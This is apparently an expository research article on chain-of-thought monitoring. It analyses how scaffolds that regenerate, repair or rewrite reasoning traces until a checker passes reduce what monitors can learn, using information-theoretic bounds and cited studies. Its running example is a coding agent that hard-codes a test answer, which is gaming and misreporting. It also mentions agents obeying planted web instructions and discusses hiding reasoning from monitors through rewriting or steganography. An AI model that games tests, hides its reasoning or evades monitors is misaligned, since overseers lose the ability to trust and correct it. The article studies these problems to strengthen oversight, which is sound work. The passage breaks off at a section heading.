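# Rewriting AI reasoning traces until they pass a check: what the final trace still reveals

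## What a reasoning trace records and how a pipeline can change it

A chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. Developers train reasoning models, which now include the most capable AI systems, to write such text at length. Writing it helps the model solve harder problems, and people can read it when they want to know what the model is doing.

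A scaffold is a program built around a language model that calls the model, checks its output and determines what happens next, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). Some scaffolds check the model's chain of thought. When the text fails, they request a new one, fix the faulty part, or reword the passage and keep the answer. The released trace, which is the reasoning text a user or overseer finally receives, may therefore differ from the original trace, which is the chain of thought as the model first produced it in that run. A released trace that has passed its check may read better than the original but contain less information about how the model reached its answer.

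### The text as working memory and as a record

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers, and within that run information moves only from the early layers to the late ones. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a result computed in a late layer can therefore reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written reasoning, which acts as working memory.

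Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand this text. This claim has weaker support. It relies on the observation that models learn to use language from human writing, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using ordinary words with meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

Experiments also suggest that the text is part of the computation. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) studied questions that models got wrong after reasoning from passages that lacked the needed facts. Adding the right passages beside the old trace fixed at most 22.9% of these failures when the model continued straight from the trace to its answer, and up to 48.9% when the program asked for the answer in a separate call. Having the model write a new trace from the right passages fixed between 42.6% and 61.0%. The old trace still influenced the answer even when the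 model had the correct evidence, though less so when the answer came from a separate call.

A reasoning trace is an incomplete record because the model does some work in every pass through its layers that never appears in words. If it can manage a step within one pass, it doesn't need to write that step down. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reasoning appears in the text at all. The first is necessity, meaning that the model can't succeed at a hard enough task without writing out its steps. The second is propensity, a tendency that can fade, which means the model may write out its steps on an easier task even though it doesn't need to.

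*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which often found that models failed to mention the factors that drove their predictions. These gaps may also be growing. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models with lower perplexity (those that predict text better) also reason better without a chain of thought, so they need to write out less of their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that chains of thought are "often meaningfully correlated" with a model's high-level reasoning but are not guaranteed to reflect its internal computations perfectly.

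### Why people monitor it

A monitor is a person or model that reads a run to detect a specified fault or misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, so that a developer can block an action before it does harm.

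One reason to read reasoning traces is that models have openly described misbehavior in them. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that exploited flaws in their reward functions or obeyed instructions planted in a web page, and whose reasoning included lines such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Evaluators have also learned from reasoning text that a model had detected that it was being tested, or that a bug in the test had spoiled the result. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from 2026, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions.

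Suppose a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code, has to write a function that counts the days between two dates. One test calls the function with 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025 and expects 366, because 2024 was a leap year. The agent's function returns 365. The agent writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code 366 for this pair of dates, and then does so. The test passes, but the function still gives the wrong count for other spans that include a 29 February. Hard-coding the answer is a shortcut, which means it satisfies the check without doing the intended task.

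A monitor that can read the reasoning needs only that one sentence, while a monitor that sees only the code has to notice an odd special case, which is easy in ten lines and much harder in ten thousand. But hard-coding a number takes almost no thought, so the sentence is there because the agent tends to write down its reasoning, and it could have made the same edit without comment.

Korbak and colleagues attribute such candour to how developers train reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning unscored. Content that would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer can therefore survive in the reasoning. A scaffold that checks the reasoning does not change the model's weights, but it does select among reasoning texts, and it selects against admissions such as the coding agent's.

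### What a verifier can establish

A verifier accepts or rejects a trace or an answer. It can be a set of unit tests, a logic solver or another language model. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally defines a verifier that examines reasoning. For a problem x and a trace with steps τ₁, …, τ_L, the verifier is a function h that takes x and the first ℓ steps. It returns YES if step ℓ is a valid inference from x and the earlier steps, assuming those steps are correct. The verifier accepts the whole trace if h returns YES for every ℓ from 1 to L.

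The function h tests whether the text is coherent, and it does not take the model's internal activations as input. A coherent text can describe reasoning that the model never did. The definition also does not require the steps to make progress towards solving the problem.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives an arithmetic example of a false pass, in which a verifier accepts a faulty trace or answer. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered 82. The right answer is 18, yet every equation in the trace is true, and a detector that checked the trace for internal consistency accepted it. Hegde found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong first attempts.

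Hegde then turned the duck trace into a small program and raised the price of an egg to $5. The program gave 205, but the model answered the altered question with 450, so it did not follow the procedure in its first trace the second time. Hegde treats such a program as a hypothesis about the procedure that the trace describes, and makes no claim about what happened inside the model. This caution is right because the model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is weak by current standards, and the same probe also refuted 45.5% of correct traces. A mismatch may therefore reflect an erratic model as much as a misleading trace.

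One program can be both a monitor and a verifier. In the coding example, a checker reads the agent's reasoning and flags the sentence about hard-coding. If the checker then alerts a developer, it works as a monitor. If the scaffold keeps retrying until the checker flags nothing, it works as a verifier. Running the same checker again on the released trace then provides almost no new information, because the trace has already passed that check.

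### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the factors that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the evidence it has. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. It counts actions and outputs as evidence alongside reasoning. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace, whether or not the trace is faithful.

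The coding agent's admission is legible, faithful and monitorable. If the sentence instead read "I will make sure leap years work" while the code still returned a fixed 366, it would be just as legible but no longer faithful. A monitor that sees only the reasoning would miss the shortcut, but one that also sees the code might still find it. Monitorability therefore depends on who is reading and what else they can see. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal measure of monitorability that distinguishes between information the text lacks and information the monitor fails to use.

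Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue from two case studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other. They asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to look for security vulnerabilities in 200 coding tasks. They found a direction in the model's activations that tracked whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability, and in a further run they neutralised the component along that direction. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that something corresponding to the stated step helped cause the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. Its exact accuracy was 0.42, whereas labelling every analysis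 correct would have scored 0.53. Across three tested models, the jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that humans had judged incorrect.

The other study had the opposite result. Li and colleagues gave the model factual questions along with a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into swayed and unswayed, but seven attempts to isolate a compact part of the network through which the claim affected the answer failed. Most of the traces mentioned the expert, but this does not show that the expert's opinion affected the answer in the way the text describes.

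Neither study is conclusive. The causal effect in the security study is borderline (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts), and Li and colleagues do not present it as a full validation of faithfulness. In the expert study, a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have got all 22 cases right, so the monitor didn't need the reasoning. The definitions support the argument better. Faithfulness links the computation to the text, while monitorability links the evidence to a reader's verdict, so either can fail while the other holds. If a monitor does as well after a rewrite as before it, that doesn't show that the rewrite preserved faithfulness, because the monitor may be relying on the code.

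### Three ways to change a trace

In **regeneration**, the scaffold discards the trace and answer that the verifier rejected and has the model write new ones. In the coding example, this removes both the first function and the sentence about hard-coding. The new answer comes from the new trace in the sense that the model writes the trace first and then continues to the code. The second attempt may contain a proper leap-year rule, or it may contain the same fixed value without a sentence disclosing it.

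Hegde's version, "detect-then-retry", generates one more trace for each question the detector flags. The scaffold then either returns the second answer or lets a selector choose between the two, in which case the released trace may be the original. The second attempt is not always independent of the first, because Hegde's scaffold chose the worked examples in the retry prompt according to how the first attempt had failed. A reader who sees only the second trace does not see this influence.

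**Repair** keeps part of the first attempt. The verifier identifies a fault, and the model revises that part and continues from there, possibly to a new answer. *SAFE* (2026) does this during generation, on questions that require several pieces of evidence. The verifier checks each step as the model proposes it. When it finds an error, it returns a diagnosis and guidance, and the model revises the step before continuing.

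A repair can also start from a finished trace. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), researchers removed a faulty step, kept the text before it, told the model that a problematic step had been there, and had it continue reasoning to a new translation. For the coding agent, this would mean removing its sentence about hard-coding and letting it continue from the failed test. The answer would again come from the new text, at least from the point of repair onward. The agent would be told that a problematic step had been there, but whether the reader knows depends on what the scaffold releases.

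A system described as repairing traces may be closer to one that generates new ones. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of generation, verification and repair, in which an error report can be as specific as saying that a step's computation yields 42 where the trace has 35. But in the published algorithm, the model receives the question and the error report and returns a whole new trace and answer each time, which is closer to regeneration with feedback. The verifier also works on a translation of the reasoning into a formal language. Because the translation might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks, Zhong and colleagues have a model extract the constraints before any model translates the trace. After five failed rounds, the loop returns the latest answer with no further check.

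**After-the-fact rewriting** changes the trace but leaves the answer or action as it was. The agent has already written the code that returns 366. A model then rewords the offending sentence, repeatedly if necessary, until the checker accepts the trace. The accepted text played no part in producing the code, although the rewriter may have kept much that was true of the original.

A summary of the reasoning shown to users is also written after the model has finished thinking, and it leaves the answer unchanged. Li and colleagues warn, though they did not test summaries, that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Some rewriting removes these features on purpose. For *MiraMind* (2025), a project on mental-health reasoning, researchers prepared training examples by rewriting a selected trace as a single best path,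 with no visible backtracking and a final conclusion that had to match the answer. They removed the dead ends to make the text easy for people to read and suitable for training smaller models, but those dead ends may be the evidence a monitor needs.

The distinction between text that produced an answer and text that followed it is not always clear. The translation researchers also tried a "hindsight" procedure, in which a model saw a reference translation and reasoned towards it. They then placed the resulting trace in a fresh prompt to produce a translation. The new translation was generated from the trace, but the model that wrote the trace had already seen the desired answer.

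Rewriting also causes a complication for agents that work in many steps, because the new text can affect their later steps. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, tested rewriting as a way to cut the cost of long reasoning. After an agent had requested an action, but before the result came back, another model condensed the reasoning behind the request without changing the request itself. Of 72 partly completed runs, 58 passed checks on the agent's actions and on the fidelity of the rewrite. The agent then continued from either its own reasoning or the condensed version, and in 151 of 172 comparisons it wrote less afterwards when it had the condensed version. The rewrite therefore clearly influenced what came next, though it had no influence on the action already requested. If the coding agent's history now reads "leap years work", the agent may later build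 on that function as though it handled leap years correctly.

### Which computation counts as the original

"The original computation" can mean three things, and the released trace relates differently to each. It can mean the first attempt, whether or not it was accepted; the accepted attempt, which led to the answer the user receives; or the whole search, including every attempt, every verdict and every choice the scaffold made.

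| Design | First attempt | Accepted attempt | Whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | Absent, unless the scaffold keeps the original | The text from which the model went on to its answer | Last attempt only |
| Repair | The part before the fault | The kept part plus the new continuation | Kept part and last continuation |
| After-the-fact rewriting | A reworded account | The same run as the first attempt, so the same reworded account | The reworded account, without the rejected drafts |

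Suppose the coding agent needs three attempts under regeneration. In the first two, it writes that it will hard-code the value, and the checker rejects them. In the third, it works out the leap-year rule and implements it. The third trace may fairly describe the function the user gets, but it doesn't show that the agent chose the shortcut twice before. A user who wants to know whether the function is sound can reasonably look only at the accepted attempt, but a developer deciding whether to trust the agent with less supervision also needs to see the rejected ones. If the third attempt instead hard-codes the value without saying so, the released trace also leaves the user uninformed about the shortcut.

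Some scaffolds keep a small part of the search in the text. In the Sudoku experiments of *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model can signal a backtrack. The scaffold then cuts the failed branch from the model's context and inserts a short note with the reason for the failure, the first move of the branch and the move that broke the rules. If the note remains in the released trace, a reader can tell that a branch failed and where it went wrong, but can't see the reasoning between those two moves.

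## What probability and information theory predict

Regeneration and after-the-fact rewriting can use the same checker and release traces that look equally clean. Rewriting removes sentences that disclose some of the shortcuts but leaves every shortcut in place, while regeneration removes only shortcuts that the agent disclosed, along with the sentences disclosing them. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, can measure how much evidence is lost in each case.

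### The most a trace can tell a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes a run with four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output (an answer or an action), and Y is the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the code hard-codes a test result. The model writes Z after reading X, and O after reading both X and Z. Y is assumed to depend only on X and O. This assumption fits hard-coding, which a reader could in principle find in the code, better than it fits the model's reason for hard-coding.

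The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain someone who knows the prompt X still is about Y. The conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X) measures how much that uncertainty falls, on average, when the person also reads the trace Z. Both are measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty.

The main theorem compares two ideal monitors, which draw the best possible inference from what they see. One sees only the prompt and the other also sees the trace. If δ is the second monitor's gain in accuracy, then

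0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), with the information in nats.

The proof starts with an ideal monitor, which names the most probable value of Y and so is right with that value's probability. Reading a trace changes the probabilities, and the largest of them can't rise by more than the total change across all values. Pinsker's inequality limits this total change to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. Averaged over all traces, the divergence equals I(Y;Z|X), which gives the bound.

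An invented example shows how loose this bound can be. A coding agent attempts the same task 1,000 times. In 900 runs it solves the task honestly, in 80 it takes a shortcut and admits it in the trace, and in 20 it takes a shortcut without admitting it. The traces contain no other clue. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always guessing "honest", which is right 90% of the time. A monitor that also reads the trace catches the 80 admissions and is right 98% of the time, a gain of 8 percentage points. The uncertainty about Y is 0.47 bits, and the trace removes 0.33 bits (0.23 nats) of it. The theorem therefore allows a gain of up to 68 points, although even a perfect monitor could gain only 10.

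A second result in the same paper, based on Fano's inequality, gives a much tighter bound here. The inequality links a guesser's error rate to the uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no property, a monitor can reach accuracy α only if the trace supplies at least H(Y|X) − h(1−α) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With 0.33 bits, no monitor of the trace can exceed about 98.04%, which is almost exactly what the ideal monitor achieves. The required information rises steeply with accuracy. When the starting uncertainty is one bit, a monitor needs 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

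A trace can reveal a lot about the output and nothing about the property. The paper splits the information that a trace carries about the output into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A trace that names the agent's variables and explains how it laid out the function helps a reader predict the code, but it may not help them predict whether the code takes a shortcut. Some information about the output is therefore necessary for useful monitoring but not sufficient. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with using I(O;Z|X) as a training reward, since a model can earn the reward with details unrelated to the monitored property. A high score also doesn't show that the trace came before the output, because an explanation written afterward can score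 well by quoting the output.

### Two errors of real monitors

Real monitors do worse than ideal ones. The framework treats a monitor of the trace as though it worked in two stages, first predicting the output from the prompt and trace, then judging whether that output has the property. Each stage has its own error:

- The **information gap** is the KL divergence between the outputs the agent would produce after this trace and the outputs the monitor expects.
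- The **elicitation error** is the KL divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement of it.

If ε is the sum of the two, the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε).

Suppose the agent writes that it will "return the expected value for this pair of dates". A monitor that doesn't realise that the code will return a fixed 366 has an information gap. A monitor that foresees this but doesn't count it as a shortcut makes an elicitation error. The researchers expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in coded text. They cite cases where misleading rationalisations distracted monitors or planted instructions hijacked them.

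If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it has no information gap, because it predicts outputs exactly as the agent would produce them. This guarantee requires the monitor to see the trace that the agent continued from, so rewriting the trace afterward breaks it. Given the rewritten sentence "I will make sure leap years work", the copy would expect a proper leap-year rule, but the code on disk returns 366. The monitor would have to learn how the rewriter behaves to fix this error, because knowing the agent better doesn't help.

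### What a rewriter can and cannot add

The theorems concern traces as the model wrote them, so applying them to rewritten traces is an inference from the framework, not a result of the paper. This inference also requires the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem by which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

Call the released trace Z′. If the rewriter sees only X and Z, then Z′ is a processed version of them, and

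I(Y;Z′|X) ≤ I(Y;Z|X).

Random choices by the rewriter don't help, because they have no connection to Y. Extra drafts don't help either. A loop that drafts, checks and redrafts a hundred times is still processing the same X and Z, provided that the checker also sees nothing else. (A checker that compares each draft with the code can pass on information about the code through its verdicts.)

Suppose a rewriter deletes 70 of the 80 admissions in the example. The agent has still taken 100 shortcuts, but the released traces show only 10. The information about Y falls from 0.33 bits to 0.034, a loss of about 90%. An ideal monitor of the trace now catches 10 shortcuts instead of 80, and its accuracy falls to 91%, one percentage point better than guessing from the prompt. A trace without an admission also becomes weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcut. Before the rewrite, 20 of the 920 traces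 without an admission hid a shortcut, or 2.2%. Afterwards, 90 of 990 do, or 9.1%, which is close to the 10% a reader would have assumed without reading any trace.

A rewriter that also sees the output can add information about Y to the trace. In the 20 silent runs, it could find the fixed value in the code and mention it. If it disclosed all 100 shortcuts, the released traces would carry the full 0.47 bits, more than the originals did. This would help a monitor that reads only the trace, but would add nothing for an ideal monitor that already sees the code. Y depends only on X and O, so I(Y;Z′|X,O) = 0.

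The same equation means that an ideal monitor with the code loses no information when a rewriter deletes the admissions. Monitors do lose information if they don't see the code or can't fully analyse it, and no real monitor can fully analyse a large codebase.

A check that selects against the agent's admissions also filters out the rewriter's disclosures, so access to the code does not by itself make a rewriter more candid.

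*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that adding text to a trace, without deleting any, never makes an ideal monitor worse at predicting a property of the output. A scaffold that releases the original trace alongside its rewrite therefore preserves all the information in the original. The proof covers only ideal monitors, and a monitor with limited attention may do worse with the longer text.

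### Regeneration changes the runs themselves

The data-processing inequality doesn't limit regeneration in this way. Regenerating produces a new trace and a new output, and therefore a new value of Y, so the second trace isn't a processed version of the first. The effect of regeneration depends on which runs the checker rejects.

Suppose the checker rejects the same 70 runs whose admissions the rewriter deleted, and the scaffold independently samples new runs until one passes. Of every 1,000 attempts, 930 pass: 900 honest runs, 10 that took a shortcut and admitted it, and 20 that took one without admitting it. The table scales these counts to 1,000 released runs.

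| Per 1,000 released runs | Original traces | After-the-fact rewriting | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 900 | 900 | 967.7 |
| Shortcuts visible in the trace | 80 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Silent shortcuts | 20 | 90 | 21.5 |
| Share of shortcuts that are visible | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| Uncertainty about Y (bits) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Information in the trace about Y (bits) | 0.33 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

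Regeneration leaves about 32 shortcuts per 1,000 released runs, about 11 of them visible in the trace. This helps a user who wants working code, because the rate of shortcuts falls from 10% to 3.2%, but it hurts a developer who monitors the traces to learn how the agent behaves, because they now show only about a third of the remaining shortcuts. Part of the fall in information is harmless, since rarer shortcuts leave less uncertainty about Y to remove. But the accepted traces also remove a smaller share of that uncertainty, 27% compared with 70% for the original traces.

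A checker that compared each trace with the code could have the opposite effect. If it rejected 15 of the 20 silent shortcuts and passed all the admissions, the accepted traces would carry about 0.38 bits, more than the originals. Regeneration can therefore make traces more informative, but in this example the checker needs access to more than the reasoning.

The benefit to the user also depends on whether the agent can find an honest solution. In a second hypothetical task, the agent takes a shortcut in every run, perhaps because the test is wrong. In 100 attempts, it admits the shortcut 80 times and stays silent 20 times. The checker again rejects 70 of the admissions. Thirty runs pass, 10 with an admission and 20 without, so the share of runs that hide the shortcut rises from 20% to two thirds. Every accepted run still contains a shortcut, and the scaffold needs an average of 3.3 attempts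 to produce one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives a formula that covers both tasks. If a fraction r of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts correct attempts with probability c and rejects incorrect ones with probability s, it rejects a fraction (1−c)r + s(1−r) of all attempts. The checker in the example has c = 1 and s = 0.7, so it rejects 7% of attempts on the first task, where r = 0.9, and 70% on the second, where r = 0. A developer who tested it only on the first task would find that 97% of accepted runs were honest, and might wrongly expect the same on the second.

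The mutual information does not measure the damage on the second task. Given the prompt, every run is a shortcut, so H(Y|X) is zero and the trace has no uncertainty to remove. An ideal monitor would know this from the prompt, but a developer new to the task would have to work out which kind of task it is. In the original runs, a trace without an admission is 4.6 times as likely on the first task as on the second (92% against 20%), so it is fairly good evidence that an honest solution exists. Among accepted runs, it is only 1.5 times as likely (99% against 67%).

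All these figures assume that redraws come from the same distribution as first attempts. Many scaffolds break this assumption by telling the model why its attempt failed. Selection alone only changes how often each kind of run passes the check, but feedback can also change what the model writes. If the feedback identifies the flagged sentence, the model may repeat the shortcut and leave that sentence out. The share of silent shortcuts could then rise further than calculated here.

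### How far selection shifts the runs, and what the retry count reveals

Let a be the pass rate, the fraction of attempts that the checker accepts. Sampling until the checker accepts a run sets the probability of every rejected run to zero and divides the probability of every accepted run by a. So no kind of run can become more than 1/a times as common as it was before. This limit is 1.08 times on the first task and 3.3 times on the second. The silent runs on the second task reach the limit, as their share rises from 20% to two thirds.

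The KL divergence between the accepted runs and the original ones is log(1/a), where a is the pass rate, because the logarithm of the probability ratio has that value for every accepted run. This assumes that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same run. If its verdicts vary at random, log(1/a) is an upper limit. The divergence is 0.073 nats for the first task, which has a pass rate of 93%, and 1.2 nats for the second.

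A divergence of 0.073 nats is so small that someone who knew the agent's original behaviour exactly would need about 41 released runs to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a filter was operating. Yet the same filter cuts the share of shortcuts that are visible from 80% to 33%. The divergence averages over all runs, most of which are honest, so it can stay low while the evidence about a rare fault nearly disappears.

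Scaffolds usually limit the number of attempts, which makes them resemble best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL divergence between the chosen outputs and ordinary ones is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier work often gave as the exact value. Their counterexample to the earlier claim is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2 however many samples the program draws, while the formula grows without limit. If "better" means "passes the check", the pass rate a is one half, so the limit of log 2 equals log(1/a).

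A scaffold that allows up to n independent attempts, and releases the last one if all fail, produces the same distribution as best-of-n with a pass-or-fail score and random tie-breaking. For five attempts, the shift is at most 0.81 nats. The actual shift is still about 0.073 nats on the first task and 0.61 on the second. The bound is useful when a developer knows the retry limit but not the pass rate, which would let them calculate the shift itself.

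The figures so far measure how unusual accepted runs would look among original ones. The reverse divergence measures how badly accepted runs represent the original behaviour, which matters more to someone trying to learn about the agent. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the reverse divergence by n − 1 − log n, or 2.4 nats for five draws. Without a retry limit, the reverse divergence is infinite because rejected runs never appear among the released ones, so no number of released traces would show what the rejected runs contained.

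The number of attempts provides some of that missing evidence. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) analyses a statistical method that draws samples until one matches an observation. If the first match comes on draw K, the estimated logarithm of the match probability is 0 when K = 1 and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1)) otherwise. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true probability. The method was developed for fitting models of human and animal behaviour, but a retry loop without a limit follows the same procedure, with acceptance in place of a match. Reversing the sign gives an unbiased estimate of log(1/a), which is exactly how far the loop has shifted the distribution.

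The estimate from a single run is noisy. It is zero if the first attempt is accepted and 1.83 nats if the fourth is. But its variance never exceeds π²/6, so averaging works well. Over 1,000 released runs of the first task, the average would be near 0.073 nats, with a standard error of about 0.008. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that drawing a fixed number of samples instead always gives a biased estimate of the logarithm, and the bias is severe when matches are rare.

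Even a single count of rejected traces can help a developer infer which kind of task the agent faces. Three rejections before an acceptance are more than 300 times as likely on the second task, where every run takes a shortcut, as on the first. An accepted trace with no admission gave a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 on its own. A scaffold that discards the count therefore discards much stronger evidence than it releases, although the count doesn't show what the rejected traces contained.

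### When a rewrite with less information helps a weak monitor

The data-processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited ability to interpret text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give encryption as the standard counterexample. If the public key is known and computing power is unlimited, an encrypted message carries the same amount of information as the plain one. A person who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted message. Decryption lets that person read it, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

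Xu and colleagues define usable information as the reduction in prediction error that the best reader in a class V can achieve by seeing the signal. This equals mutual information if V contains every possible reader, but if V is limited, processing the signal can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information easier to use and creates none. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. This measure can also grow through computation alone.

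A rewrite can therefore remove information and still help a monitor. Suppose the 80 admissions in the first task are deep inside very long traces, where a small monitor finds only 30 of them. A rewriter shortens every trace, dropping 20 admissions and moving the other 60 to the opening line, where the small monitor finds them all. An ideal monitor's information falls from 0.33 bits to 0.23, while the small monitor's rises from 0.11 to 0.23, so whether the rewrite is an improvement depends on which monitor the developer uses.

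This is the best theoretical argument for tidying traces, but it holds only if the rewriter keeps the admissions and makes them easier to find. A rewriter that aims only to pass a check for suspicious content will tend to make the admissions harder to find and everything else clearer, which hurts both monitors.

Usable information also explains why a monitor that reads the trace can be more accurate than one that reads the output. An ideal monitor of the output is at least as accurate as an ideal monitor of the trace, because Y depends on the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a practical monitor can be more accurate with the trace when the trace states plainly what the code only implies. If a rewrite deletes the agent's admission, a practical monitor can therefore become much less accurate, even when it has the code.

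Text can also contain information that the agent can use but the monitor can't. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, by its effects. Two models of similar ability attempt a task with and without the trace. The first may know the code, and the second is a trusted model that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the first model's improvement minus the second's. If a trace raises the first model's test pass rate by 20 points and the trusted model's by 5, the gap is 15 points, and the trusted model can't use three quarters of the usable information.

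The method suits rewritten traces because it needs no sample of normal reasoning for comparison, and rewriting changes what normal text looks like. It could show whether an agent still gets help from an accepted trace that a comparable reader can't get. It would not detect information that the rewrite removed for everyone, since neither the agent nor the reader could use it.

### Properties that the output does not settle

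The framework requires Y to depend only on the prompt and output. The researchers behind it are unsure whether it extends to properties of the computation itself, such as whether a model realised it was being tested. For such properties, the trace may contain evidence that the output lacks. Two runs can produce the same hard-coded 366, one because the agent misread the task and the other because it decided to cheat. If a rewrite removes that difference from the trace, even an ideal monitor with the full code loses information.

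In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) address the computation more directly by asking whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the trace or bypasses it. They require a faithful trace to be sufficient, complete and necessary. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if someone who has read it learns little more about the answer from the prompt. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer.

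A trace written after the answer can easily pass the first two tests. If its last line states the answer, the trace is sufficient because no uncertainty about the answer remains. It is also complete because the prompt has nothing left to add. It can't be necessary, though, for an answer that already existed. Jia and colleagues point out that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity, because a tester has to change the trace and observe what happens to the answer. But feeding a rewritten trace back to the model and asking for a new answer tests only whether the model can use the text, not whether the text produced the answer that the user received.

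These properties are also difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Measures based on entropy and on gradients (how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's internal representation) also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but a measure of necessity based on KL divergence ranked it lower. A single score of this kind would be weak evidence that a rewritten trace is faithful.

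A monitor's success rate can be similarly misleading when the monitor is meant to detect a cause. Fu and colleagues consider tests in which researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect its influence on the answer from the trace. Some models would have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₀ be the rate of hinted answers without the hint and p₁ the higher rate with it. The hint then caused at least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers given with it. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in a fraction T of all hinted answers given with the hint, its detection rate for the answers that the hint caused lies between (T + R − 1)/R and T/R, with both limits held between 0 and 1.

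Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, so R is 0.6. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in 70% of the hinted answers detects between 50% and 100% of the answers that the hint caused. More runs would not narrow this range, because they would not show what each run would have done without the hint. If a rewriter then removes mentions of the hint until the monitor reports its influence in only 40% of the hinted answers, the range becomes 0% to 67%, and the monitor is no longer guaranteed to catch any of the answers that the hint caused.

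## Experiments that retry or revise work until a check passes

The error rates in the examples above were invented, but researchers can measure real ones on coding benchmarks by letting a model retry until its code passes a few tests, then running the accepted code against many more. Most of these experiments score only the accepted code or text, so they provide indirect evidence about reasoning traces. VeriCoT, a system from 2025, checks the reasoning itself.

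### Resampling against incomplete tests

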